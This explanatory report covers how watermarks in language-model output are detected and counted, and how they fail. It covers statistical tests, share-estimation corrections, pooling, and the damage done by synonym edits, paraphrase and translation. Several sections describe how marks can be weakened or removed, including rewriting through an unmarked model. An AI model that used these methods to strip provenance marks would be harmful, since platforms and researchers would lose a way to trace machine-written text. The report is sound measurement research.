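textGrain's detector might miss some texts because it simply adds up one score per token. Another way of combining the same scores might need less text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee studied this in October 2026 and found that the sum is the best available test in one sense but not in another.

The first sense concerns very faint marks. It applies to longer and longer texts in which the mark also grows fainter, because the wording is more predictable or people have replaced more of the words. Below a certain strength, no test can find the mark. When textGrain uses a fixed number of columns, as it does by default, the sum finds marks down to essentially that limit. If the number of columns grows with the text and the entropy budget is large, the evidence can be concentrated in a few unusually high scores. Adding these to all the ordinary scores dilutes them,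 so the sum misses marks that another test would find.

The second sense is speed. If the strength of the mark stays fixed while the text gets longer, the chance of missing it shrinks roughly like e^(−*cT*), so a larger *c* means that fewer tokens are enough. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that the sum's *c* is always smaller than the best possible one, by an amount that depends on how the mark shifts the scores. For example, if a faint mark makes high percentiles slightly more common than low ones, with the frequency rising in a straight line, their formulas give the sum a *c* of about three-quarters of the best value. The sum would then need about a third more text to reach the same low rate of misses.

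They propose a replacement that uses the same information. It checks whether more than half the tokens have scores in the top half of what unmarked text would produce, whether more than a quarter are in the top quarter, and so on. It then takes the most surprising result and corrects for having tried several cutoffs. This test matches the best possible performance in both senses.

However, these theorems also concern very long texts. The replacement's false positive rate is guaranteed to stay within the chosen limit at every length, but its threshold is conservative, which makes the mark harder to detect in short texts. For a 200-token text and a 1% limit, the test needs 123 tokens in the top half if no other cutoff provides evidence, while a test of that cutoff alone would need 117. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee didn't try their test on real text, so it is not yet known whether it would find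 more 150-word reviews than the sum does.

In Meta's experiments, the shape of the score made little difference. When Sander and colleagues changed it in two schemes related to Gumbel-max, detection changed by at most 2 percentage points. Weighting each token by its entropy, so that a nearly forced word counts for as little as a tenth of a freely chosen one, helped much more. Across all the schemes, it raised the share of 200-token answers detected by 4 to 23 percentage points.

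The counter can't read the entropy directly from the text. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Invisible Entropy* that existing remedies for low-entropy text under green-list schemes assume access to the original model. Sander and colleagues estimate the entropy with a separate language model. Their false positive rate stays valid whichever model they use, because the weights don't depend on the key. But the counter would have to run a language model over every document, which takes far more computation than recomputing hashes.

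Xiang Li, a co-author of OpenAI's technical report, told Desmarais that short texts are a "basic limitation" of watermarking and may not contain enough evidence even with more computation. That seems right, because a better test can use the evidence more efficiently but can't add evidence to a sentence that could hardly have been worded differently.

### Which texts would a meter miss?

Short posts are the most likely to be missed. At OpenAI's ratio of tokens to words, a 30-word comment has about 40 tokens. In the green-list example, fewer than half of watermarked comments that short would pass a 1% threshold, and far fewer would pass a strict one. For reviews of 75 to 150 words, detection depends heavily on the model, the temperature and the threshold. Analysing many short texts together can partly solve this problem, because a group of reviews may contain enough evidence even when no single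 review does.

The mark is much easier to detect in essays and long articles. Sander and colleagues asked the 9B model for answers of at least 800 words and marked them with three variants of Gumbel-max. At a false positive rate of 1%, they detected 98–100% of the answers from the first 256 tokens and all of them from the first 512 or more.

Extra length doesn't help nearly as much when the content is predictable. Using the first 256 tokens of each answer to 500 programming problems, detectors found textGrain in 46% of answers and SynthID-Text in 50%. Two reasons are code's exact syntax and its repetition. About 11% of positions in the code repeated an earlier window, compared with 2.3% in the long prose.

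The mark is even harder to detect in mathematics. The team also tried problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using the 9B model with a smaller model drafting its tokens. The false positive rate was again about 1 in 1,000. Even with OpenAI's own recipe for combining textGrain with drafting, they found the mark in only 3% of solutions at 256 tokens and 38% at 2,048. For SynthID-Text, detection rose from 2% to 19% over the same range. With the same textGrain recipe at the same strength, they had found the mark in 89% of 200-token answers to ELI5 questions. A meter would therefore miss most of the mathematics solutions even at 2,048 tokens, which is longer than many newspaper articles.

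OpenAI found a similar pattern in its own tests, with significantly lower detection rates for mathematics and cooking recipes than for other text, according to Cybernews. Factual writing also leaves little choice of words, as in Anthropic's *Principia* example, so an encyclopedia entry or a list of opening hours would be harder to detect than an opinion column of the same length.

The weakness isn't limited to the products of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *EntroBench* (Qin, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight watermarking methods, each with tuned settings, on seven tasks at three levels of entropy. Even with tuning, the methods did not perform consistently across the levels. Stronger marks also lowered output quality by amounts that varied with the task, so a provider can't simply strengthen the mark for code and recipes.

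### How the mix of texts tilts a count

These differences can skew comparisons between providers, because their models don't all write the same kinds of text. Suppose two providers each wrote 10,000 of the documents in a collection, and both mark everything with textGrain. Four-fifths of the first provider's documents are explanations and the rest are code, while the second provider has the opposite mix. If the detector finds 91% of the explanations and 46% of the code, as in Meta's tests, it finds 8,200 of the first provider's documents and 5,500 of the second's. The first provider would then appear to have written 60% of the two providers' documents, when it actually wrote 50%.

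Counting words instead of documents would reduce the bias from length, because texts too short to detect contain few words. It wouldn't fix the bias from genre, because a missed page of mathematics may have as many words as an essay that the detector finds easily.

A narrower collection would help more. If the counter looks only at hotel reviews of 150 to 200 words, genre and length are nearly the same for every provider, and the remaining differences in detection rate come mostly from the models, their settings and the strength of each mark. For a broad sample of the web, the counter would need to know each provider's detection rate in each genre. One average rate per provider would be enough only if that provider's mix of genres in the sample matched the mix in the test.

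A text's language could also bias the count, but it's hard to tell by how much. The ELI5, programming and AIME tests all use English questions, so their rates don't show what would happen in Hindi or Polish. David Friedman's figures suggest that Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English, which would give the detector more tokens to score in a Mandarin review. But twice as many tokens could contain much less than twice the evidence, because when the software splits a word into several tokens, the first often makes the others easy to predict, and those add little evidence.

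Translation may well weaken the mark too, because the original text leaves Claude less choice of words than it has when composing freely. A provider whose customers mostly translate product pages into Polish could be undercounted for both reasons. Correcting for this would require tests on Polish translations by that provider's own models.

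## How do detections become an estimate of a provider's share?

The share of documents that a detector flags is not the provider's share. It includes false alarms, and it leaves out documents that the provider never marked or whose mark the detector missed. Four quantities connect the two:

- *s*, the provider's true share of the documents
- *c*, its coverage, which is the fraction of its output that carried a mark when its models generated it
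- *d*, the detection rate for marked documents after people have edited and posted them
- *f*, the false positive rate

The flagged share, *F*, is then

*F* = *s* × *c* × *d* + (1 − *s* × *c*) × *f*

The last term covers every document without this provider's mark, including human writing, other providers' text and anything this provider left unmarked. Solving for the marked share gives

*s* × *c* = (*F* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

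and dividing by *c* gives the provider's share. Epidemiologists use the same correction to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Ye (2026), in *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text*, cites a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen for it.

Suppose a provider wrote 2% of a collection of 100,000 documents and watermarked all of them. With an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, the detector flags 1,600 of the provider's 2,000 documents and 980 of the other 98,000. In total it flags 2,580 documents, or 2.58% of the collection, and 38% of the flagged documents are false positives. The correction still recovers the true share, because (2.58% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 2%.

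But the analyst has to know *d*, *f* and *c*. If editing has cut the real detection rate to 17%, the detector flags only 1.32% of the documents. An analyst who still assumes 80% would put the provider's share at 0.4%, a fifth of the true figure.

An error in the detection rate or the coverage multiplies the estimate, while an error in the false positive rate adds to it. The analyst who wrongly assumes 80% would get a fifth of the true share every month, so a rise from 2% to 4% would still look like a doubling, as long as people's editing habits stayed the same. If the analyst assumes a false positive rate of 1% and it is really 1.2%, the estimate of any small share goes up by about a quarter of a percentage point. That is a minor error for a provider with 20% of the documents, but it would more than double the estimate for a provider with 0.2%.

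For very small providers, chance can push the flagged share below the false positive rate, which makes the estimate negative. Rounding each negative estimate up to zero makes the average over many sites or months overstate small providers' shares.

### If nobody knows how much of the mark survived

The flagged share of 2.58% is compatible with a wide range of true shares. If the detector found every marked document, the provider's share would be 1.6%. If it found 17% of them, the share would be 9.9%, and if it found only 2.58% of them, the provider could have written the whole collection. Ye proves more generally that the upper limit on the share is always 100% unless one assumes that some of the mark survives editing, because a marked document edited heavily enough looks the same as an unmarked one.

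The lower limit requires only a reliable false positive rate, so a count could show that a provider wrote at least 1.6% of the documents even if nobody knew how people had edited them.

To get a useful upper limit, Ye assumes a minimum amount of surviving mark and calculates the lowest detection rate consistent with that minimum. The calculation also needs limits on how predictable the model's words were and on how many tokens people replaced while leaving the preceding words unchanged. In the Gumbel-max scheme, such a replacement makes the text look less marked than human writing. The scheme selected the original token partly because the key assigned it a high number, so the number for any token it rejected tends to be lower than chance would give.

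Ye tested the method on text from two small open models, OPT-1.3B and Qwen3-1.7B, marked with either the Gumbel-max or the green-list scheme. Each test collection had 2,000 documents, of which 400 were marked and randomly edited. Under the assumption that at least 30% of the signal survived in each marked document, the method gave a range of roughly 14% to 38% for the share, and the true share was 20%. This range rules out a share of one half, but a charge based on its upper limit would be nearly twice what the provider owed.

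Longer documents narrow the range. In a simulation with a true share of 20%, the average upper limit fell from 36% for 100-token documents to 22% for 1,000-token ones. Weaker assumptions about survival and predictability raised the average upper limit for 100-token documents to 78%. Ye's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants helped derive and check its proofs, so the exact limits should be verified independently.

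The best threshold for counting can be very different from the best one for judging a single document. When Ye simulated 50-token documents with a true share of 20%, the upper limit on the estimated share was 45% at a threshold with a 5% false positive rate, but 32% at one with a 40% false positive rate. The looser threshold helps because the correction divides by the gap between *d* and *f*, which is widest at a loose threshold when documents are short and weakly marked. However, the analyst then has to know the 40% rate very precisely, since an error of one part in forty would shift the flagged share by a full percentage point.

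### Scoring short texts together

With pooling, the analyst averages the scores of all the posts and compares the result with the averages expected from marked and unmarked text. This requires no threshold because the analyst doesn't have to decide whether each post carries a mark.

Take a million posts of 30 tokens each, and suppose that 25% of the tokens in unmarked text are green and 40% in marked text. If a provider's models wrote 2% of the posts and marked them all, 25.3% of the 30 million tokens should be green. The estimate is

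(25.3% − 25%) / (40% − 25%) = 2%

The standard error is only about 0.05 percentage points, even though a detector would struggle to judge any single one of these posts.

The estimate is vulnerable to error in the assumed 25% baseline. The signal is only a surplus of 0.3 percentage points over that baseline, so an error of 0.1 points in the baseline shifts the estimate by about 0.67 points, or a third of the true share. That shift is more than ten times the standard error, and collecting more posts won't reduce it.

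In *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, Han and Hashimoto (2026) designed a watermark purely for this kind of pooled count. They wanted individual texts to be hard to identify, partly because people who fear being tracked paraphrase their text, which ruins the count. The software generates a complete answer and hashes it with the key, which labels it green or red with equal odds. It returns the answer if it is green, but if it is red, it returns it with a probability of only 37% in the most private setting they tested, and otherwise starts again with a new answer.

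About 73% of marked answers are then green, compared with 50% of other texts. A green label is therefore weak evidence about any one text, but the earlier formula still gives the provider's share of a collection, with 73% and 50% in place of *d* and *f*.

In mixtures of 2,000 web-text passages, the average estimate was within about 0.4 points of the truth, although individual estimates commonly missed by several points. A harder test used only 100 essays, all written for the same prompt. The typical error there was about 11 points with a somewhat less private setting. Estimates were worse for code than for essays because the model had fewer ways to answer.

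More privacy requires a larger sample. By the same formula, the most private setting would need about 4.7 million texts to bring the standard error down to 0.1 points. The label also depends on the exact wording, so changing one word gives the text a new label at random. The scheme might work for posts that people paste unchanged, but providers would have to adopt it in place of their current token-by-token marks.

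### Can the marked proportion be worked out from the text alone?

In the pooled example, the analyst knew that 40% of the tokens in marked text were green. In practice, that percentage depends on how freely the model could choose each word, which an outsider can't see. In *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the proportion of marked tokens could be worked out without knowing that percentage.

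One approach is to treat a text as a mixture of marked and unmarked tokens. A fraction ε of the tokens still carry the mark, and their scores follow the pattern for marked text. The other scores follow the known pattern for unmarked text. ε is identifiable if only one value of it could produce the overall pattern of scores. Otherwise, no amount of data would be enough to determine it.

Under the green-list scheme, ε is not identifiable. Each token is either green or red, so the scores of a large collection reduce to one number, the proportion of green tokens. If that proportion is 31% and the baseline is 25%, then 40% of the tokens might carry a mark that makes them green 40% of the time, but it could also be 20% of the tokens with a green rate of 55%, or 10% with a green rate of 85%. All three produce exactly 31%, so a larger sample would not help tell them apart.

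A standard statistical method will still return an estimate that looks stable and precise, but it can be wrong. Li and colleagues analysed a version of maximum likelihood that breaks ties with a small penalty on large values. When half the tokens are marked, the baseline is 30% green and the marked tokens are 90% green, the estimate settles at about 62% under their formula instead of 50%.

Gumbel-max scores are more informative because they can take any value between 0 and 1. In unmarked text, 10% of the scores fall below 0.1. In marked text where the model has an even choice between two words, only 1% do, because the scheme favours words with high numbers. As the cutoff approaches zero, almost all the scores below it come from unmarked text, so counting them gives an estimate of how much unmarked text there is.

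This works under conditions that Li and colleagues set out. The scores must be continuous, and the model must never give any token a probability of 1. As the cutoff falls towards zero, the proportion of marked scores below it must shrink faster than the proportion of unmarked ones. There must also be a limit on how much more common any score can be in marked text than in unmarked text. Gumbel-max meets these conditions, and so does the inverse transform watermark, which puts the vocabulary in a keyed order and uses a keyed random number to pick a point along it. SynthID-Text isn't one of the three schemes they analyse.

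Their simplest estimator counts only the low scores. Suppose 7% of the scores in a text fall below 0.1, where unmarked text would have 10%. The estimated share of marked tokens is 1 − 7/10 = 30%. This is slightly too low, because a few of the low scores come from marked tokens. A lower cutoff reduces the bias but leaves fewer scores to count.

A better estimator uses reference text known to be fully marked. If 1% of its scores fall below 0.1, the estimate becomes (10 − 7) / (10 − 1) = 33%, which is correct for this example. This is the same correction for false alarms and misses, applied to tokens instead of documents.

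The most accurate estimator weights every score according to how much more common it is in marked text than in unmarked text. The best weights depend on ε, the unknown, so the software starts with a guess, calculates ε, updates the weights and repeats until the answer stops changing. Li and colleagues prove that, given a good enough estimate of the marked pattern, no method based on the same scores can do substantially better in the worst case.

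They tested all three on 500 passages of 500 tokens, in which software had marked a chosen fraction of the tokens with the Gumbel-max rule. For comparison, they tried an existing method that labels each token as marked or unmarked and counts the labels. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Model, text and temperature | Labelling each token | Low scores only | With reference text | Weighted scores |
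|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, news-like, 1 | 25.4 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| OPT-1.3B, news-like, 0.7 | 12.3 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| OPT-1.3B, scientific, 1 | 27.5 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news-like, 1 | 26.3 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news-like, 0.7 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scientific, 1 | 23.6 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Labelling each token did badly because locating marked tokens is harder than estimating how many there are. The weighted scores were very accurate at a temperature of 1, but their error rose to 7.5 points for Llama at 0.7, where the model's choices are more predictable. At that lower temperature, counting only the low scores did better than either method that used reference text.

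ε measures how much of the mark is left, so even a perfect estimate of it isn't the provider's share. If the key's numbers depend on the three preceding tokens, changing one word can spoil four scores. When someone replaces a scattered 10% of a model's tokens, only about 66% of the scores keep their link to the key, although the model chose 90% of the words. An analyst also can't tell from reference text how many documents have lost their mark completely. Ye shows that even an analyst who knew exactly how fresh marked text scores couldn't lower the upper limit on the share of documents below 100% without assuming that some minimum amount of the mark survives.

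### How many tokens would that take?

Reference text also greatly affects how much data is required. With reference text, halving the error takes the usual fourfold increase in tokens. *Sample Complexities of Estimating Gumbel–Max Watermark Proportions* (Chai and Wang, 2026) analyzes the case without reference text.

Their answer depends on Δ, the smallest probability that the model leaves for all tokens other than its favourite. If Δ is 0.1, the model never gives any token more than a 90% chance. For *N* tokens, the guaranteed error of their estimator shrinks in proportion to

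*N*^(−(2/π) arctan √Δ)

With Δ = 0.1, the exponent is about −0.195, so halving the guaranteed error takes 35 times as many tokens. With Δ = 0.01, it takes more than 50,000 times as many. Chai and Wang also prove that any estimator based on the same scores must slow down in roughly this way when Δ is small.

An analyst with the key could also look at the keyed numbers of the words the model didn't choose. Suppose the model is equally likely to choose either of two words. The Gumbel-max rule always picks the word with the higher number, whereas unmarked text contains the lower-numbered word half the time. If the lower-numbered word appears at 30% of such positions, 60% of those positions must be unmarked. Chai and Wang extend this idea to larger vocabularies and recover the usual rate, in which halving the error takes four times the data.

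However, their method multiplies the required number of tokens by (1/Δ)^(*V* − 1), where *V* is the vocabulary size. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so with Δ = 0.1 the multiplier is a 1 followed by 50,271 zeros. The result is of theoretical interest, but the method is unusable with a real language model.

These are worst-case results, which allow for any sequence of word probabilities within the limit, and real text may be easier. A cooperating provider can generate as much fully marked reference text as it likes, so Chai and Wang are probably too pessimistic for this use when they call such text "rarely available in practice". The difficulty is matching the subjects, languages and temperature settings of the text that the provider's customers publish, because a reference made from chatty answers would misrepresent a collection of product descriptions.

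### Repeated and quoted text

All the standard errors so far assume that the texts are independent. If the million pooled posts consisted of 10,000 different texts, each posted 100 times, they would provide no more evidence than 10,000 posts, and the standard error would be ten times larger, about half a percentage point.

Copies can also bias the baseline. Under Han and Hashimoto's scheme, every copy of a text gets the same label. If one stock comment makes up 1% of a collection of mostly human posts, a green label for that comment raises the estimated share by about 2 points in the scheme's most private setting, and a red label lowers it by the same amount. The error is the same for a collection of any size, as long as the comment remains 1% of it.

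Even short phrases can skew the estimate in a token-by-token scheme. Suppose the key's colours depend only on the previous token, and 4% of the million posts contain the words "highly recommend", each word being one token. If "recommend" happens to be green after "highly", the phrase alone adds 0.1 points to the proportion of green tokens, a baseline error that shifts the pooled estimate by 0.67 points. With another key, "recommend" might be red after "highly", and the estimate would be slightly too low.

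Counting each sequence once across the whole collection, rather than once per document, would remove most of this error. Another option is to measure the baseline on posts that people wrote on the same site before the provider started marking, since none of them can contain its mark. Scoring the collection with a hundred unused keys would also show how large these errors typically are, though not the direction of the error for the provider's own key.

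Removing copies changes what the count measures, though. If the aim is to limit crowding, copies should count because each one takes up space. The analyst can test one copy and multiply the result by the number of copies, as long as the standard error is based on the number of different texts.

When documents quote a provider's text, the provider's share also depends on whether we count documents or tokens. To imitate articles and web pages with some machine-written content, *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* (2024) used test documents with 300 watermarked tokens out of 3,000. In a collection of such documents, the provider's text would appear in every document but make up only 10% of the tokens. A journalist who quotes a long chatbot answer would produce the same pattern. Ye excludes documents with several sources from the analysis because they can't be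 assigned to a single author. Counting tokens seems fairer for these documents, since counting documents would attribute a whole article to a provider because of one quoted paragraph.

### Which documents to sample

An estimate can be accurate for the documents tested but wrong for the whole collection. Ye counts only documents with at least 50 tokens that the detector can score. For example, a site might have 10,000 reviews, of which 4,000 are long enough. If a provider wrote 10% of the long reviews and 2% of the short ones, its share of all the reviews would be 5.2%, but a perfect count of the eligible ones would give 10%. Pooling the short reviews would bring them into the estimate, but the estimate would then rely more heavily on the baseline.

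Detection rates rise with document length, so Ye sorts the eligible documents by length into three groups (50–99, 100–199, and 200 or more scorable tokens). Ye then estimates the share within each group and weights the results by group size.

The estimate also depends on whether the random sample is of pages, sites or search results. Suppose 100 websites have one human-written page each, and another site has 900 pages that all came from one provider's model. The provider's share is 90% of the pages but about 1% of the sites. Its share of search results might differ from both, depending on how the search engine ranks the large site.

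A random sample can be drawn from a list of every document in the collection, but usually only the platform has that list. An outsider has to rely on what a crawler can reach, which excludes pages behind a login and spam that moderators have already deleted. If one provider's text is more common in the missing part, correcting for detection errors won't reveal it. Anyone who charges providers based on the count would have to choose the list and the sampling method in advance, since each provider would benefit from the version that makes its own share look smallest.

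### Which errors shrink with more data?

The example with a true share of 2% shows how differently the errors behave. The table assumes that the documents are independent, and that the analyst still uses a detection rate of 80%, a false positive rate of 1% and full coverage.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate with 10,000 documents | Effect with 1 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in which documents the sample includes and the detector flags (standard error) | ±0.20 points | ±0.02 points |
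| False positive rate is really 1.2% | +0.25 points | +0.25 points |
| Detection rate is really 70% | −0.25 points | −0.25 points |
| Coverage is really 90% | −0.20 points | −0.20 points |

With 10,000 documents, random error is about as large as the other errors and can hide them. With a million documents, random error shrinks but the other errors remain, so the analyst would report a very narrow range around the wrong number.

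Ye measured this effect in simulations by setting the real false positive rate up to one percentage point below the assumed one, depending on the threshold. The largest gap Ye found in about 12,000 human documents was similar. When the true share was 5%, the calculated range contained it in 99.5% of trials with 2,000 documents, 71.5% with 20,000 and none with 100,000, because larger collections narrowed the range while the error in the assumed rate stayed the same.

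Measuring the false positive rate on a separate reference set of human documents fixed this in every simulated setting, but widened the range. For 100,000 documents and a true share of 5%, the average range was 3.4% to 6.1% when the analyst knew the false positive rate exactly, 2.2% to 7.4% when it was measured on 40,000 reference documents, and 0.4% to 9.5% with 4,000. Estimating small shares would therefore require a large reference set for each key, written by people who resemble the human authors in the collection being counted.

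Measuring the detection rate requires far fewer documents. A thousand marked documents are enough to measure a rate of 80% with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which would change an estimated share of 2% by only 0.03 points. But people would need to have edited those documents in the same way as the ones in the collection. Testing freshly generated documents would measure the wrong rate, even with a million of them.

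## What is left of the mark after editing, paraphrase or translation?

A count depends on the detection rate for text as people post it, and public claims about that rate conflict. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) groups users' objections to text watermarks into four claims, including that the mark is useless because anyone can easily remove it and that it is inescapable because nobody can. Both are partly right, because a pasted answer keeps its whole mark and a translated answer keeps almost none of it.

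### Why the position of the edits matters

Changing one word can spoil the scores of several tokens, because the word also belongs to the windows of the tokens that follow. The damage therefore depends on both the number of changes and their positions.

Evenly spaced edits do the most damage to the watermark. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* considers an editor who replaces every other token with a synonym, in a scheme where each token's green list depends only on the key and the token before it. Half the original tokens remain, but each now follows a replaced one, so no token's score still reflects the watermark.

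Edits damage the mark much less when they are grouped together than when they are scattered. In a 400-token passage with a window of four tokens, rewriting 40 tokens in one block spoils 44 scores, or 11%. Changing 40 tokens at random places spoils about 41%. Cutting or moving a paragraph spoils only the scores at the joins, because the seed depends on the neighbouring tokens, not on the position in the document. Someone who deletes a chatbot's introduction and adds a closing line therefore leaves most of the mark in place.

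ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* describes SynthID-Text as a green-list variant, whose three-token window Google later lengthened, combined with tournament sampling and some caching. If both marks start out equally strong, scattered edits should weaken SynthID-Text more than a green list that looks at only one preceding token, because SynthID-Text's window is longer.

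Even a thorough rewrite tends to keep some runs of words, but many of these are names, technical terms and stock phrases, which carry little evidence of a watermark even in unedited text. The fragments useful to a detector are those where the model could have written something else and the editor kept the model's wording.

### Synonyms

OpenAI tested textGrain on 400-token passages after replacing some words with synonyms. According to Cybernews and Mondo's *ChatGPT dobija nevidljivi vodeni žig*, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when a tenth of the words changed, and to 17% when a quarter did.

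The mark fades more slowly than those figures suggest, because a passage that scores just below the detector's fixed threshold counts as a miss, however much of the mark remains. We can roughly estimate how much was left by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve and that the false positive rate was 1%, as in OpenAI's test of passage lengths. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above the average score for unmarked text. On the same scale, OpenAI's detection rates correspond to an average score for marked passages of about 3.7 before editing, 2.7 with a tenth of the words changed and 1.4 with a quarter changed.

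| Words replaced | Detected at 400 tokens (OpenAI) | Estimated signal left | Estimated length needed for 92% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 100% | 400 tokens |
| 10% | 66% | 73% | 740 tokens |
| 25% | 17% | 37% | 3,000 tokens |

The last column follows from the square-root rule for length. If 37% of the signal is left, the text must be about seven times as long to reach the original score. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee derive the same relationship for edited text. If a fraction ε of the scores keep their link to the key, the number of tokens needed grows as 1/ε² for both textGrain and the Gumbel-max rule, so either mark needs four times as much text when half the scores are lost.

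These estimates are also consistent with the explanation that edits spoil windows. If each score depends on a token and the two before it, randomly changing a tenth of the tokens leaves 0.9³ = 73% of the scores intact, and changing a quarter leaves 0.75³ = 42%. If each score depends on a token and the three before it, the figures are 66% and 32%.

The difference between signal and detection matters for counting. An analyst who didn't know that people had changed a quarter of the words would miss about 80% of the provider's share by counting flagged passages, as in the earlier example, but about 63% by pooling the scores.

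Synonym tests imitate editing poorly. *RMCW* (2026), a paper on a different watermark, shows a news report in which software replaced many of the words with entries from WordNet, a dictionary database. The software mistook the preposition "at" for the chemical symbol of astatine and replaced it with "atomic number 85". People also edit less evenly than the software does. They rewrite the opening, cut a paragraph they dislike and leave the rest alone, which should preserve more of the mark than the same number of scattered synonyms. OpenAI's 17% is therefore better read as the result for one level of editing than as a forecast for posted text.

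Editing damages a mark that carries a message more than one that only has to be detected. *WeaveMark* (2026) tested multi-bit schemes, which could in principle hold a code for the provider, on texts of 200 tokens. With 30% of the words replaced, its own scheme recovered a 12-bit message 20% of the time, and a rival scheme, RSBH, 26% of the time. For 16-bit messages, the rates were 7% and 10%. RSBH did worse than WeaveMark when only 10% or 20% of the words were replaced. The paper attributes RSBH's lead at 30% partly to its window of one token instead of two, and partly to a stronger push on the model's word choices, which lowers the quality of the text. If all providers shared one mark with a code in it, the analyst could often detect the mark but not identify the provider.

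### Paraphrase by people and by models

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the most encouraging evidence. It tested green-list marks in text that people or unmarked language models had paraphrased, or that had been mixed into longer documents written by people. The marks became weaker but were still detectable, because paraphrases tend to keep short runs of the original text and sometimes longer ones. After strong paraphrasing by people, the detector needed an average of 800 tokens to find the mark at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

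That is about 600 words, more than most reviews or comments contain. But the threshold was very strict. By the square-root rule, the same surplus of green tokens would be detectable after about 240 tokens at the 1% false-positive rate that OpenAI used. The main reason for caution is that a provider can strengthen a green-list mark by distorting the model's odds further. The providers of Claude and ChatGPT have promised not to change the odds, so the result doesn't carry over to those models.

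More recent results are less favourable, even for green lists. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, Pletenev (2026) ran marked text through a program that paraphrases one sentence at a time. The green-list detector then reached an AUC of 0.81, meaning that a randomly chosen marked text outscored a randomly chosen unmarked one 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detector catches only about 14% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

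Models that paraphrase a whole document at once change the text more. *RMCW* also shows its news report as paraphrased by DIPPER, one such model. The result reads far better than the synonym version, but it reorders and condenses the story so much that substantially less of the mark is likely to remain, according to *RMCW*.

"Paraphrase" covers very different amounts of change, which may explain some of the conflicting claims. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes what OpenAI wrote in 2024 about an earlier method that it never released. OpenAI wrote that the method was highly accurate and held up against local changes such as paraphrasing, but less well against changes to the whole text, such as translation or rewording with another model. Changes to the whole text are the greater worry for an analyst, because a user can make them in a few seconds with no effort.

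### Translation

When a person or a program that adds no watermark translates an English text into Polish, almost no sequence of tokens survives. The detector computes its seeds from Polish tokens that the original model never wrote, so the translation scores like any other Polish text. Only names, figures and untranslated terms stay the same, and they carry little of the mark.

In *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, Zhiwei He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested three watermarking methods on two language models and found that none of the marks held up consistently across languages. As a remedy for green lists, they proposed giving words with the same meaning in different languages the same colour. This can work where words correspond one to one, but the correspondence breaks when a translator turns one English word into three Polish ones or drops it because the grammar doesn't need it.

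The marks now in use have no such remedy. Lupa.cz's *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU* reports that OpenAI itself says translation or heavy rewording reliably removes textGrain's mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists translation as one reason Claude's text may carry no detectable mark.

Lupa.cz also gives detection rates of 42% to 69% for unedited text that ChatGPT writes directly in European languages other than English. The earlier worry about Polish product pages was justified, at least for textGrain. At 42%, a provider's Polish text would yield fewer than half as many hits as the same amount of text with a 90% detection rate, and any later editing would reduce the number further.

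### Can any mark survive every rewrite?

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Hanlin Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) define a strong watermark as one that nobody with realistic computing power can remove without making the text noticeably worse. They prove that no such watermark exists if two assumptions hold.

The first assumption is that the person rewriting the text can tell whether a version is as good as the original. The second is that they can make small random changes that preserve its quality often enough, and that a long series of such changes can turn one good answer into practically any other.

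Suppose someone makes one small change to a text after another and keeps only those that don't make it worse. The text remains a good answer, but after enough changes its wording no longer depends on the original. Only a small fraction of all good answers can match the watermark key, since otherwise the detector would also flag many texts that the provider's model never wrote. The edited text therefore very probably lacks the mark. This argument applies however the watermark works, and the person needs neither the key nor a model as capable as the one that wrote the original.

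Both assumptions are open to dispute. The first is that an editor can judge quality, which is easy for a product description but hard for a legal opinion, where a small change of wording may alter the meaning without the editor noticing. The second fails when there are only a few good ways to write something, as with a proof or a list of opening hours, because small harmless changes then can't take the text far from the original. But a watermark also needs freedom of wording, so an editor can usually make many harmless changes to any text that can carry a strong mark.

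The theorem is about someone determined to remove the mark. A count can still be useful if some people do this, but those making it need to know how much of the mark is left in an ordinary month of posts. Lupa.cz is sceptical about judging single documents, but it expects the marks to help platforms and researchers measure the total volume of AI text and trace campaigns that publish thousands of texts unedited. That seems plausible as long as unedited text is the easiest to post and nobody loses anything by being counted. If each detected text cost its publisher money, a mass publisher could send its texts through an unmarked model first, and the count would miss the text it was meant to limit.

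### Marks based on meaning, and guarantees against a few edits

One way to address these problems is to tie the mark to something that a paraphrase doesn't change. In a meaning-based watermark, the seed comes from the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact tokens, so replacing a word with a synonym should hardly affect the seed. Other designs take a finished answer, choose a set of words that suit its subject, and have a second model add them.

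Researchers can push a language model towards a formal or cheerful style by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token. If a provider always added a secret direction, a detector might recover it by running the text through a model again and inspecting the activations. Pletenev tested this on two families of models, using directions for formality, sentiment and complexity, and a random direction as a control.

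After sentence-level paraphrasing, the best direction reached an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.81 for the green list, with both marks held to a similar loss of fluency. By the same bell-curve estimate, 0.65 means detecting about 4% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate. The push seems to shift the style of the whole text without leaving anything specific to recover, and it became easy to detect only when it was strong enough to spoil the writing. This result covers only one design and doesn't rule out marks that derive their seed from the meaning of each sentence, but it shows that a paraphrase can remove a mark even when the mark doesn't depend on particular words.

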